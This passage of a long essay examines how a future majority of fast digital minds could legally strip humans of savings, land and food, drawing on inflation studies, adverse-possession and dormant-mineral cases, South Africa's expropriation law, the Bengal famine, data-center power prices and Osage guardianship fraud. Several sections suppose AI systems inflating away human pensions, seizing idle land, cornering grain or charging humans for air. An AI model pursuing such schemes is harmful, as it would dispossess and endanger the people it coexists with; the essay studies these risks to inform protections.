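The middle class loses most from surprise inflation because it keeps so much of its money in deposits. The rich lose most when markets adjust to the inflation, because they own more long-term bonds. Nearly 85% of households over 75 would lose, by an average of half to one and a half years' income. Among households headed by someone 35 or younger, about three-quarters would gain, mainly because their mortgages would shrink in real terms. The government would gain between 5.2% and 13% of GDP.

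Doepke and Schneider leave out traditional pensions, reasoning that the employer bears the inflation risk. A retiree whose pension stays fixed in dollars would lose more than they estimate. They also count only the direct change in the value of debts, not how the government would use its gain. American retirees might get some of it back through lower taxes or better benefits, and many of the young people who gain from inflation are their own children. Under a digital majority, if the government shared its gain equally, almost all of it would go to digital minds.

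In that respect humans would resemble the foreigners in the study. By the end of 2004, foreigners held so many dollar claims that the same inflation would have cost them between 6.9% and 12% of American GDP. Doepke and Schneider call inflation a powerful tool for implicitly defaulting on debts to foreigners, who can't vote against it.

### Two percent every four weeks

Digital minds could inflate away human savings without noticing. A mind running at 13 times human speed lives through a year in four weeks. If a central bank serving such minds aimed for 2% inflation per subjective year, as many central banks now do per calendar year, prices would rise 2% every four weeks, or about 29% a year. The digital minds would consider prices stable. After five years, a human's fixed pension of $50,000 would buy what $13,800 had bought at the start, and after ten years, what $3,800 had bought.

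At 100 times human speed, the same target would make prices rise about sevenfold in a calendar year. Even a pension that rose with prices every January would lose 86% of its purchasing power by December. Germans solved this problem for wages by renegotiating more often, but bondholders couldn't renegotiate. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that wages changed about every nine months when inflation was near zero, every 60 days once it passed 100% a year, and at least every 30 days once it passed 200%. New deposits might pay enough interest to keep up with inflation, so mainly humans with contracts from before the change would be at risk.

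### Growth with a fixed supply of money

Rapid growth could make bondholders rich instead. Suppose the economy produces $1,000 trillion a year and humans own bonds worth $400 trillion. If the money supply is fixed and people keep spending it at the same rate, total spending stays at $1,000 trillion however much output grows. When output has grown a thousandfold, prices have fallen by 99.9%, and the bonds buy a thousand times as much. The table compares this with the outcome if the central bank creates more money.

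| Money supply | Prices | What the bonds buy | Bonds as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fall by 99.9% | 1,000 times as much | 40% |
| Grows 1,000-fold | Stay the same | The same | 0.04% |
| Grows 2,000-fold | Double | Half as much | 0.02% |

The first outcome would bankrupt many digital borrowers, because a mind that borrowed to build a data center would owe the same number of dollars while the price of computing collapsed. Bondholders who had done nothing would hold claims worth 40% of a year's output in an economy a thousand times larger. The digital majority would have a strong reason to create money, and most human economists would advise it to.

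Keeping prices stable would be dilution rather than expropriation if nobody had promised lenders anything else. If the currency's founding rules had fixed the supply of money, the lenders would be in Perry's position, and a court could tell them that they had lost nothing because the dollars they got back would buy as much as the ones they had lent. Whoever spends the new money first would get goods for it, so it also matters whether the government shares it equally, gives it to borrowers or uses it to buy back bonds held by humans.

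Doubling prices would take half of what human bondholders had left but give the majority only 0.02% of a year's output. The majority would be much more tempted to inflate early on, when human claims were still large compared with the economy.

### What inflation can't reach

Inflation would hurt digital creditors as well as human ones, including digital banks with long-term loans and digital minds that had saved for retirement in cash. These creditors would resist inflation more effectively than humans could. But digital minds could also avoid the losses more easily by lending for shorter periods. A one-week loan would last 19 subjective years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, so digital lenders could set a new interest rate every week while humans were still holding ten-year bonds. In Doepke and Schneider's terms, digital lenders would be in the case where markets adjust at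 once, and humans would be closer to the case where every year is a surprise.

Governments that inflate away their debts usually pay more to borrow afterwards. In 1924 Germany had to borrow abroad at 7% and promise repayment in foreign currencies. Such terms would deter a digital government that still needed human lenders, but one that could borrow from digital savers a week at a time might not care what humans thought of its long-term bonds.

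Humans could ask for claims tied to a price index, as some government bonds are. The protection would depend on which prices the index included. Suppose digital minds spend 99% of their money on computing and 1% on food, and the index reflects that spending. If computing gets 50% cheaper and the price of food doubles, the index falls by almost half. A pension tied to it would then buy about a quarter as much food as before. A claim on goods themselves would be safer. In 1923 a power company in Mannheim issued certificates for between 500 and 10,000 kilograms of coal, and a human pension fund could demand rice or kilowatt-hours. But a legislature could void these promises, as Congress voided the gold clause.

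Land and shares are the simplest protection against inflation, because their prices can rise along with everything else. In Germany, though, shares did very badly overall during the inflation, although those of heavily indebted companies did better. Inflation wiped out homeowners' mortgages, but the state held rents down and from 1924 taxed owners on what they had gained. Still, a German who owned a house in 1924 was far better off than one who had lent money against it. Humans who learned this lesson would buy land and shares and might then leave them alone for decades, which would expose these assets to laws on abandoned property.

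## Idle property: squatters, dormant rights and unclaimed accounts

Most legal systems limit how long an owner can neglect property and still keep it. In England and the United States, a person who openly occupies land without permission for long enough can become its owner, under a doctrine called adverse possession. Some American states cancel rights to underground minerals that nobody has used for decades. Every state takes custody of bank accounts, wages and shares whose owners have lost touch. Owners who lose land or minerals usually get no compensation. These rules all set their time limits in years, so they could be dangerous to humans under a digital majority that lives much faster.

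### How a property company lost a field

J.A. Pye, an English property company, owned 23 hectares of farmland in Berkshire and let its neighbours, the Grahams, graze animals there. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the company refused to renew the grazing agreement for 1984 because it hoped for permission to develop the land and thought grazing might make that less likely. It sold the Grahams that summer's grass for £1,100 and then stopped answering their letters, so they carried on farming. They would have willingly paid rent if Pye had asked, and accepting it would have protected the company, because possession is "adverse" only when the occupier has no permission.

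An owner then had 12 years to sue for his land, but Pye did not sue until 1998. The High Court gave the field to the Grahams, the Court of Appeal gave it back to Pye, and in 2002 the House of Lords gave it to the Grahams again. Judges who ruled for them disliked the result. The trial judge called it "illogical and disproportionate", and Lord Bingham could not see why the Grahams should pay nothing for the land. Pye put its loss at over £10 million, while the government valued the field at £785,000 in 1996, when the 12 years ran out, and £2.5 million in 2002.

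Pye then sued the United Kingdom in the European Court of Human Rights. A panel of seven judges ruled for the company by one vote, but in 2007 the Grand Chamber reversed the ruling by ten votes to seven. The majority classed the loss as a "control of use" of land rather than a "deprivation", so the court's usual demand for compensation did not directly apply. They also noted that Pye could have stopped the limitation period from running by asking for rent or going to court, and held that the value of the land made no difference.

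The Law Commission, which reviews English law, had listed four reasons for adverse possession: it settles old claims, keeps land on the market when an owner has vanished, protects people who spend money on land they wrongly think is theirs, and makes ownership cheaper to check. The Commission thought these reasons were much weaker where a public register names the owner, as it named Pye.

The British government added that land is scarce and owners should be encouraged to use it. Five dissenting judges replied that if a state wants a registered owner's land put to use, it should buy the land at a fair price. A digital majority short of land would probably find the government's argument more convincing than the dissenters did.

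Parliament had already changed the rule. Since October 2003, a squatter on registered land has been able to apply for ownership after ten years, but the owner gets a warning and can object. If the owner objects, the squatter normally loses, and the owner then has two years to evict him.

### Mineral rights in Indiana

American landowners often sold the surface of their land and kept the coal or oil beneath it. After a few generations, dozens of heirs might each own a fraction of the minerals, and a company that wanted to drill had to find all of them. *Dormant Mineral Statutes* (1979) describes the search as sometimes "prohibitively expensive or physically impossible".

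Indiana passed a law in 1971 that gave mineral rights to the owner of the surface if nobody had used them for 20 years. The mineral owner could prevent this by extracting the minerals, collecting rent on them, paying any tax on them, or filing a short claim with the county. People whose rights had already been idle for 20 years had two years to file.

In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on two groups of owners who had missed the deadline. One group held shares in the minerals under 132 acres of Gibson County. Their rights lapsed in September 1973, but they still leased them to an oil company in 1976 and 1977. In April 1977 the surface owner announced the lapse in a local newspaper.

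The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the owners had lost their rights through their own neglect, so the state had not taken their property and owed them no compensation. Indiana also did not have to warn each owner, because the law presumes that owners know the rules about their property.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, argued that most people reasonably assume their property is safe until somebody tells them otherwise. Indiana could have made the surface owner give notice before taking the minerals, at little cost. The law let anyone who owned at least ten mineral interests in a county file late for any they had accidentally left out of a claim. The majority accepted this exception because large holders are more likely to mine. A digital legislature could use the same reasoning to forgive late filing only by owners of at least a thousand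 plots, few of whom might be human.

Stevens did not decide whether a state could presume abandonment after fewer than 20 years, or whether it could do so for property that people don't really "use".

### Money the states are holding

An owner can benefit from shares and savings for decades without doing anything. American states presume that such property is abandoned when the owner has been out of contact for a set time. The wait is usually three to five years for bank accounts and shares, often one year for unpaid wages, and 15 years for traveller's cheques. The bank or employer must then hand the property to the state.

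States now hold an estimated $70 billion or so in unclaimed property, less than 0.1% of American wealth. They take custody of it mainly because banks and companies would otherwise keep the money or use it up in fees. Custody is much gentler than adverse possession, because in most states the owner or his heirs can claim the money at any time.

A state usually sells the unclaimed shares it receives and owes the owner only the price it got. California sold Chris Taylor's Intel shares without his knowledge. Taylor, an Englishman who had worked for the company, sued, and in 2007 a federal appeals court told the state to stop such sales until it gave owners better notice.

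When a state sells unclaimed shares, the owner loses more if the economy is growing quickly. If share prices double every year, shares that the state sells for $100,000 would have been worth about $102 million ten years later. An owner who came forward then would get only the $100,000. The state would benefit if he never claimed it, as Delaware already does from unclaimed property, which is one of its largest sources of revenue.

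### South Africa's nil compensation

South Africa's constitution lets the state expropriate property for compensation that is "just and equitable". A court must weigh market value along with the property's current use, its history, past state subsidies and the purpose of the taking. Much of that history involves the Natives Land Act of 1913 and later racial laws, which drove millions of Black South Africans off their land. The preamble to the Parliament of South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) reprints the constitution's compensation clause in full.

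Section 12(3) of the Act lists circumstances in which "it may be just and equitable for nil compensation to be paid". The law firm Werksmans counts four: the owner isn't using the land and is holding it mainly in the hope that its price will rise; the owner has abandoned the land by failing to control it despite being reasonably able to; the land belongs to a state body that got it for nothing and doesn't need it; and the land's market value is no more than what the state has already invested in it.

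The list is not exhaustive, since the Act says "including but not limited to". *Land seizure and South Africa's new expropriation law* (Creamer Media, 2025) still describes the scope as narrow, because nil compensation applies only to land. It also notes that the Act gives officials no guidelines for deciding when nil compensation is fair.

President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Act in January 2025, but it had not come into force by March 2026. The Western Cape High Court heard a challenge to it that August. The challengers include AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaners, and the Democratic Alliance, which belongs to the governing coalition (Hawker, 2026, in *Unpacked*).

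The Sunday Times' *Presidency defends ‘just and equitable’ standard in Expropriation Act* (2026) reports the main arguments over nil compensation. Mark Oppenheimer, for the Rule of Law Project, told the court that Parliament had tried to amend the constitution to allow it but failed to get the required two-thirds majority. He said an ordinary law could not make that change, and that nobody can "pay an amount of nothing". Ramaphosa's lawyer, Ngwako Maenetje, answered that the constitutional standard has not changed. He argued that zero is only sometimes the result of a fair inquiry, and that an owner who disagrees can go to court.

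The judges had apparently not ruled by 27 August, when *The economics of the land question* (Maseko, 2026) described the judgment as still to come. In another case that May, a South African appeal court ruled against the City of Tshwane, which had been ordered to rehouse people living unlawfully on private land and had tried to expropriate the land instead. The court found that the city had no power to do this and that the occupiers' long stay had not ended the owner's rights, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* (2026).

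AfriForum's chief executive made a version of the precedent-cost argument when he told The Citizen (*High Court showdown*, 2026) that Zimbabwe's land seizures had hurt the poor as well as the landowners. Maseko reports that foreign investment in South Africa fell sharply between 2018 and 2022, when uncertainty about policy was greatest. But the pandemic and the aftermath of a huge corruption scandal fell in the same years, so the drop doesn't show how much a threat of nil compensation frightens investors. Maseko thinks poor access to finance, title deeds and water holds land reform back more than the argument over section 12(3) does.

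Many human landowners would meet the Act's "main purpose" test under a digital majority. A retired couple holding an empty plot until data centers raise its price would be doing what the Act describes, as Pye was while it waited for planning permission. The couple might also be unable to use the land. Maseko writes that a new South African farmer can wait 24 months for water rights, and the farmer's land would look idle during the wait. A hostile legislature could refuse permits or power connections to human owners and then take their land because they weren't using it.

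### Twenty years in a week

To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, Indiana's 20-year limit would last 20,000 subjective years. Few digital legislators would want to leave a useful mineral deposit unused for that long. They might keep the 20-year limit but count it in subjective years, so that it would expire in about a calendar week.

| Rule | Limit | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times |
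|---|---|---|---|
| Unused minerals in Indiana | 20 years | 73 days | 7 days |
| Squatters in England before 2003 | 12 years | 44 days | 4 days |
| Most American bank accounts | 3 to 5 years | 11 to 18 days | 26 to 44 hours |
| Indiana's grace period for filing | 2 years | 7 days | 18 hours |
| Objecting to a South African expropriation | 30 working days | 10 hours | 1 hour |

To a digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a human's two-week holiday would last 38 years. If the English rule counted time at that speed, a robot that moved in on the day the owner left would own the house before the end of the first week.

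Fast economic growth would be a reason to shorten time limits on property claims in a digital society. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and leaving a site empty for that year would waste far more than it does now. Time limits also exist because witnesses die and papers go missing, but digital minds could keep perfect records of who owned what, so a claim 1,000 subjective years old might be as easy to check as a new one.

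Shortening the limits would probably cause little alarm among digital owners. A fast mind could easily file a claim within a week, and the rule would apply to everyone, so *d* in the earlier model, the loss in value of other property, might be close to zero. Some digital minds would object, though. Ems that had retired to human speed would have the same trouble as humans, and a mind whose owner or creditor had switched it off for a month would wake up to find its accounts gone.

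### Does mowing the lawn count?

English courts judge whether someone possesses land partly by how people commonly use land of that kind. Grazing cattle and cutting hay were enough to show that the Grahams possessed the land because farmers commonly use grassland that way. If all the surrounding plots held servers that ran day and night, a judge might decide that people there commonly use land for computing, and that a garden with two chairs in it is vacant.

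People also leave their property unused for periods that would seem very long to digital minds running 1,000 times faster than humans. A field that lies bare from August to March is idle for about 580 subjective years. A house is empty for 14 subjective months while its owner spends ten hours at work. A shareholder who votes at every annual meeting does so once every 1,000 subjective years, and someone who owns shares through an index fund may never vote.

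A court could avoid these problems by asking what an attentive human would do with the property, as judges already allow for the seasons when they look at farmland, but that depends on the judge caring about human habits. Indiana's law was better because an owner who paid a small tax or filed a claim kept his rights even if he had mined no coal. Under such a rule, a human who pays property tax every year would be safe if the period were measured in calendar years.

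### Notice and human deadlines

Pye was the registered owner throughout and still lost its land. Registration protected owners only after Parliament required squatters to apply for ownership and gave owners a chance to object. People who are not on the register are worse off, because nobody knows where to send them notice of a claim. Maseko says that about 17 million South Africans live on unregistered communal land.

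The notice must also reach humans in a form they can deal with. Stevens assumed that owners could keep up with changes in the law. A legislature that ran at 1,000 times human speed and passed 100 laws in each of its own years would pass about 270 every calendar day, and a human who missed one might lose his house. Under Brennan's rule, the person who wants the property must first write to its owner, so humans would not have to read every new law. The deadline for replying would still have to allow for sleep, travel and hospital stays.

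South Africa's Act already adjusts its deadlines to human life. The 30 days for objections exclude weekends, public holidays and the days from 20 December to 7 January, when much of the country is on holiday. A legislature could also rule that nobody loses property in less than, say, ten calendar years.

An alternative is to count each owner's subjective time. Humans would keep their 20 years, and fast minds would get a week of calendar time. But a mind that someone had switched off would experience no time, so its property could stay idle forever. A minimum in calendar time would protect switched-off minds and retired minds that run slowly as well as humans, so it would be more likely to survive a digital vote than a privilege for humans alone. The digital majority would have to leave some sites empty for longer, and it might object if humans held the best land.

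Humans could also have software file a claim for them every day. If the law accepted such filings, a dead person's software could keep their accounts open for centuries, so legislators would probably require proof that the owner was alive and still interested in the property. Owners could meet that requirement by hiring an honest digital agent to answer the notices.

A treaty might hold better than any of these rules, since a legislature can quickly repeal its own deadlines. The Rule of Law Project complained in the South African case that foreign investors may have treaties to rely on when the state takes their property, while citizens have only the constitution. Maenetje replied that the two groups come under different legal regimes and can't be compared. Humans who still had something to bargain with might prefer the foreign investors' position. A treaty could protect their deeds and accounts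 for as long as the other side honoured it, but they would still have to match what digital minds were willing to pay for food and electricity.

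## Prices of food and energy: the Bengal famine and the data-center boom

A human could keep his house, his shares and his savings and still starve if food became too expensive. Suppose he lives on $20,000 a year and spends $4,000 of it on food. If food prices rise sixfold, the same food costs $24,000 a year, and he goes hungry.

The economist Amartya Sen explains famines in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) using the concept of exchange entitlement. A person's exchange entitlement is the range of goods he could get by trading what he owns, including his ability to work, or by using it to produce something. He faces starvation if he can't get enough food in either of these ways, unless someone gives him some.

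A person who sells a quantity *q* of one thing at a price *p*, and buys all his food at *f* per kilogram, can buy *qp*/*f* kilograms. If the price of rice doubles, a barber who gives as many haircuts as before at the same price can buy only half as much rice. Sen calls this a trade entitlement failure, whereas a farmer whose own crop dies suffers a direct entitlement failure. In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, published the same year, he stresses that his theory concerns the legal ways of getting food, so a famine can happen while the courts enforce every contract.

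### Rice and wages in Bengal

Bengal was a province of British India that is now divided between India and Bangladesh. In 1942 Japan conquered Burma, which had sold rice to Bengal, and that October a cyclone damaged the province's main winter crop. Famine followed in 1943. According to the Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal*, between one and two million people died. Sen argues that the commission's own method gives about three million.

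Sen disputes that the famine happened because Bengal ran out of rice. By his count, the supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After adjusting the official crop figures, adding wheat and allowing for population growth, he estimated that Bengal had about 9% more grain per person in 1943 than in 1941.

Rice prices rose anyway. A maund of rice, about 82 pounds, cost 13 to 14 rupees in Calcutta in December 1942 and 37 rupees by the following August. Rural wages rose much less. In Birbhum district, a labourer's daily pay rose 35% between December 1941 and May 1943, while rice became more than five times as expensive. A day's pay bought more than five pounds of rice at the start of that period and about 1.3 pounds at the end.

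Sen calls this a "boom famine". The government was paying for the war partly by printing money, and soldiers, builders and factory workers spent their wages on food. Other provinces banned grain exports, so high prices in Bengal could not draw in supplies. Traders and farmers held rice back because they expected its price to rise. As villagers ran short of money, they stopped buying fish, milk and haircuts, which ruined the people who sold them.

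A survey that Sen uses recorded the occupations of rural families before and after the worst of the famine.

| Occupation in January 1943 | Destitute by May 1944 |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Peasant farming and share-cropping | 1.3% |

Fishermen suffered most, partly because the army had taken their larger boats to keep the boats from the Japanese. Share-croppers owned no more land than labourers, but they received a share of the rice crop, so the price of rice mattered less to them.

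Calcutta's workers were also safe. The city's factories supplied the war effort, and the government and employers provided cheap food for more than a million employees and their families. Starving villagers walked to the city, and by October 1943 at least 100,000 of them were living there. The government then passed a law to remove them.

Most humans under a digital majority would be in the same position as the farm labourer or the barber, because they would live on money and buy all their food. They would also lack the one advantage Calcutta's workers had, a government that needed their work.

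### Was there really enough rice?

Critics think Sen understates the fall in supply. In *The Bengal Famine*, the economist Peter Bowbrick objects that 1941 was itself a year of shortages and local famine, so having more grain than in 1941 doesn't show that Bengal had enough.

*'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, finds little evidence that traders hid enough rice to cause the Bengal famine. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, and found almost no illegal hoards. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also fell less in early 1944 than they should have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks. According to the paper, even a normal harvest gave each person only about a pound of rice a day, so a small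 shortfall could be deadly.

Ó Gráda's evidence weakens Sen's claim that there was no serious shortage, especially because Sen relied on poor crop estimates. But Ó Gráda agrees that the shortfall alone would not have caused such a disaster, and he blames wartime priorities. The British war cabinet knew of the shortage but offered no more than 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and 50,000 tons of wheat, which was to be held in Ceylon until further instructions.

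If Sen is right, an economic boom could starve people without any fall in the food supply. If his critics are right, a digital economy would probably also have to reduce the harvest, which it could do by using farmland for something else.

### Crops or solar panels

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, according to the UN, or roughly 2,000 square metres for each human. People who eat little meat need less. In the United States, the corn grown on 2,000 square metres sells for about $380 a year, at 186 bushels an acre and a little over $4 a bushel.

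Solar panels on the same plot would earn much more. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical large American solar plant produces the equivalent of 11 to 13 watts per square metre on average, day and night. Assuming a cautious 10 watts per square metre, the plot would produce 20 kilowatts, or about 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the American wholesale price in 2025, that is worth about $8,800.

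The human body runs on about 100 watts. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, a digital mind uses 1/120 as much energy as a human. The plot could therefore feed one human or power 24,000 digital minds.

Most of the $8,800 pays for the panels, so the landowner gets much less. Solar companies often pay around $1,000 a year to rent an acre, whereas American cropland rented for an average of $161 an acre in 2025. A 2,000-square-metre plot would therefore rent for about $500 a year for solar and $80 for crops. If automation made panels cheaper while the price of power stayed the same, more of the $8,800 would go to the landowner.

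A farmer who rents land would have to match what a solar company would pay for it. The table assumes that growing one person's food costs $300 a year, besides rent.

| | Farm rent today | Solar rent today | Panels almost free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for one plot | $80 | $500 | $8,000 |
| Crops for one person | $380 | $800 | $8,300 |
| Left to a human with a $5,000 pension and no land | $4,620 | $4,200 | Can't buy enough food |
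| Left to a human with ten plots and no pension | $420 | $4,200 | $71,700 |

Someone who owns exactly one plot can always afford all but $300 of his food, whatever happens to rents, or he can grow it himself. Anyone with more land than he needs for food gains when rents rise. Most homeowners would lose, because a typical American house stands on much less than the half-acre needed to feed one person. Shares in companies that own land would also help. A digital legislature could still take the gains through a land tax.

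For many Bengalis, owning a little land was not enough protection. People in Bengal made about 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, mostly small sales to pay for food, and 23% of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. In four areas, rice land sold for 175 to 352 rupees, compared with roughly 150 to 200 in 1939, but the price of rice had risen much more. Owning land protects people only if they can afford food until they can sell the land at a good price.

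People without land would be more like horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 but only about 3 million by 1960. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses horses to answer people who think the gains from trade will always support humans. He points out that comparative advantage assumes both parties keep existing. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their hay and the land needed to grow it.

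Digital minds might not compete for farmland immediately. Eight trillion of them, using less than a watt each, would need about 670,000 square kilometres of solar farms, an area nearly the size of Texas, and there is enough desert for that. But if the population grew 24-fold, the solar farms would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland. A population that doubled every month would grow that much in less than five months.

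### Data centers and electricity bills

Data centers already compete with households for electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. It sets the price of this capacity by auction. The last column below shows the monthly cost of capacity for a household that uses 2.5 kilowatts at the peak, if its supplier passes on the full price.

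| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Household's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $21 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $25 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $25 |

The last two prices would have been higher, but they hit a cap that PJM and Pennsylvania's governor had agreed on. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost for the year beginning in June 2025 to data centers, including some that companies had only planned.

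The national effect is less clear. The average household electricity price in the US rose about 5% in 2025, faster than other prices, but utilities were also replacing old lines and paying more for gas. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley found that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Data centers seem to raise bills most when they open faster than companies can build power plants.

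Electricity bills became a political issue. In November 2025, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, and Georgia's voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's main power company. In January 2026, the White House and several governors urged PJM to make technology companies pay for new power plants. Texas paused grid approvals for data centers in August 2026.

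Households can push back like this because they have the votes. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect large new data centers in an emergency to keep power on in homes. Under a digital majority, most voters would live in data centers and might want the grid operator to disconnect human homes first.

### Squeezes and monopolies

If food becomes more expensive because digital minds buy land they can use more profitably than farmers can, that is an ordinary price rise, not expropriation. New suppliers can end it by growing more food or building more power plants.

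In a deliberate squeeze, the buyer wants the price to rise. Suppose a faction of digital minds buys the world's grain and lets it rot, so that humans have to sell their land to eat. The faction would lose money on the grain and hope to make it back on the land. The world harvests about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, worth around $750 billion at $250 a tonne. That is less than 0.1% of a year's output in the $1,000 trillion economy of the earlier examples. Even at ten times the usual price, the faction would spend less than 1%.

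Humans could protect themselves quite cheaply by storing grain. A person needs about 250 kilograms a year, which costs roughly $60 plus storage. Sen thinks a large public stock would have helped to stop speculation in Bengal. Humans would have to control the reserve, since a government that wanted to price them out of food could refuse to open the warehouses.

A monopoly over a necessity could last much longer. People can't live without water, so a single owner could charge them nearly everything they had. In practice, rivals limit the price. Desalinating seawater costs up to about $1 a cubic metre, so even a person far from any river could have 50 litres a day for less than $20 a year, plus the cost of piping it. The monopolist therefore needs a law that keeps rivals out, or control of the electricity their plants would use.

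Bolivia passed a law of this kind. In 1999 it gave a private consortium exclusive rights to supply water in Cochabamba, and those rights threatened to cover wells that residents had dug themselves. Water bills rose sharply, and large protests forced the government to cancel the contract in April 2000. Protests by a human minority might not have the same effect if digital minds did not need those humans.

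Air is free because nobody can stop others from breathing it. But oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires, so digital minds might prefer to do without it. They could vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They could then give everyone already born free oxygen for life and charge later generations the market price. The atmosphere contains more than a quadrillion tonnes of oxygen, so removing it would be an enormous project. It would be much easier to fill the buildings of a machine city with nitrogen. Humans who entered would have to buy air by the hour, even if they owned a house there.

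### Would growth make food cheap?

Economic growth has made food much cheaper so far. American households spent more than 40% of their budgets on food in 1901 and spend about 13% now. Robots could farm more cheaply than people do, and factories might make food without farmland. Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that microbes fed with solar power could produce about ten times as much protein from a given area as any staple crop.

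A factory that turned a tenth of its electricity into edible energy would use 1,000 watts to feed one human, which would cost about $440 a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Once such factories existed, competition for fields could not push the price of basic food far above $440 plus the cost of running the factory, so the $8,300 in the table would no longer apply. The solar panels needed to power food production for all 8 billion people would cover about 5% of today's cropland.

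Cheap food would then depend on cheap electricity. At $1 a kilowatt-hour, the electricity needed to produce one human's food would cost $8,760 a year, while a digital mind's own electricity would cost $7.30. Digital minds could therefore bid electricity up to a price that most humans could not survive, while each spent less than a third of the $25 a year that earlier examples assumed it costs to run one.

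Builders would respond to a price like that by covering deserts with solar panels, and the price would fall again, but humans would have to survive until then. In Bengal, the price of rice nearly tripled in eight months. The next winter's crop was the largest in the province's history, but it came too late. Cheaper food would not bring back people who had starved or return land that they had sold.

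Yudkowsky disputes the argument, made by some optimists, that AIs far more capable than humans would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so if AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, yet Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. He would if he wanted to, but being rich doesn't by itself make him want to.

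This is a good answer to people who hope for charity, but humans with money could offer to pay. If they owned 0.01% of a solar-system economy, they would have more than 200,000 times the cost of Earth's sunlight, assuming they paid the same price per unit as everyone else. So humans who kept even a tiny share of total wealth might be safer once the economy had spread through the solar system than while it was still competing for land on Earth. But Yudkowsky assumes AIs that could ignore property rights, and money would not protect humans from them.

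Humans also don't clearly own sunlight. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach build a tower that shaded its neighbour's swimming pool, because the neighbour had no legal right to the light. Solar collectors in space could block sunlight from farms without trespassing on them, and a court could rule that the farmers had lost nothing that belonged to them. Humans could try to buy a permanent right to sunlight now, while no one else has a use for it, but they would need to be sure that the contract meant what they thought it did.

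## Deception and guardianship: the Osage oil fortune and AI persuasion

A human who bought a right to sunlight from a much cleverer seller might discover that the contract gave him something else. If the seller lied to get his signature, that is fraud. Undue influence is pressure that replaces the owner's will with someone else's, and it needs no lies. In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an English religious sisterhood and given its head almost everything she owned. Under the order's rules, she could not ask outsiders for advice without permission. The judges thought she could have recovered what was left of the money if she had not waited too long after leaving.

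In guardianship, a court decides that a person can't manage his affairs and gives control of his property to someone else, without needing his signature. He still owns it, but he can't sell it, spend it or give it away. In the 1920s, the Osage people of Oklahoma lost money to all three methods at once.

### The Osage and their guardians

In the 1870s the US government moved the Osage from Kansas to a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. When Congress divided the land among them in 1906, Chief James Bigheart insisted that the tribe keep the minerals in common, according to *Reign of Terror*, an Osage Nation fact sheet. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received an equal share of the oil and gas income, called a headright, which passed to their heirs.

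By 1923 the reservation had 8,579 oil wells, which brought in $27 million a year. That was about $12,000 per headright (roughly $230,000 in today's money), at a time when American output per person was under $800. One Osage family of five received more than $65,000 in 1926, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society.

The Secretary of the Interior could give a "certificate of competency" to Osage adults he thought able to run their own affairs. Under an act of the U.S. Congress (1921), adults without a certificate received $1,000 a quarter, about a third of what a headright was earning, and the government invested the rest. If an adult had a legal guardian, the guardian received the money.

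This act did not order a guardian for every Osage of at least half Indian ancestry, though popular accounts say it did. Oklahoma's county courts appointed the guardians, who were mostly local white lawyers and businessmen. The courts routinely found Native Americans incompetent without considering their mental abilities. One woman got a guardian because the court took her saving money as a sign that she didn't understand its value. Another law Congress passed the same day in 1921 let members of the Quapaw tribe escape restrictions on their land if the Secretary found them "as competent as the average white man" in business.

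Federal officials had limited power over the guardians. A county court declared an Osage woman named Rosa Lasley incompetent in 1919. Two years later, the Interior Department stopped paying her guardian, who had not accepted its conditions on how to invest her money. In *Work v. United States ex rel. Lynn* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the department had to pay the guardian, up to $1,000 a quarter.

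### Control, fraud and murder

Some guardians were honest, but the system rewarded dishonesty. Dishonest guardians charged large fees. Some kept their wards' allowances so low that the wards had to borrow from them, and then took assets worth far more than the debts. Others obtained headrights by trickery. The government charged about two dozen guardians with corruption in 1924, and all of them settled out of court.

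A podcast transcript published by BNN Bloomberg describes a local family that handled the estates of three Osage relatives and then became involved in the guardianship of the orphan who inherited. The man who wrote one of the wills also became its executor. When the same people write the will, settle the estate and manage the heir's money, no one else checks their work.

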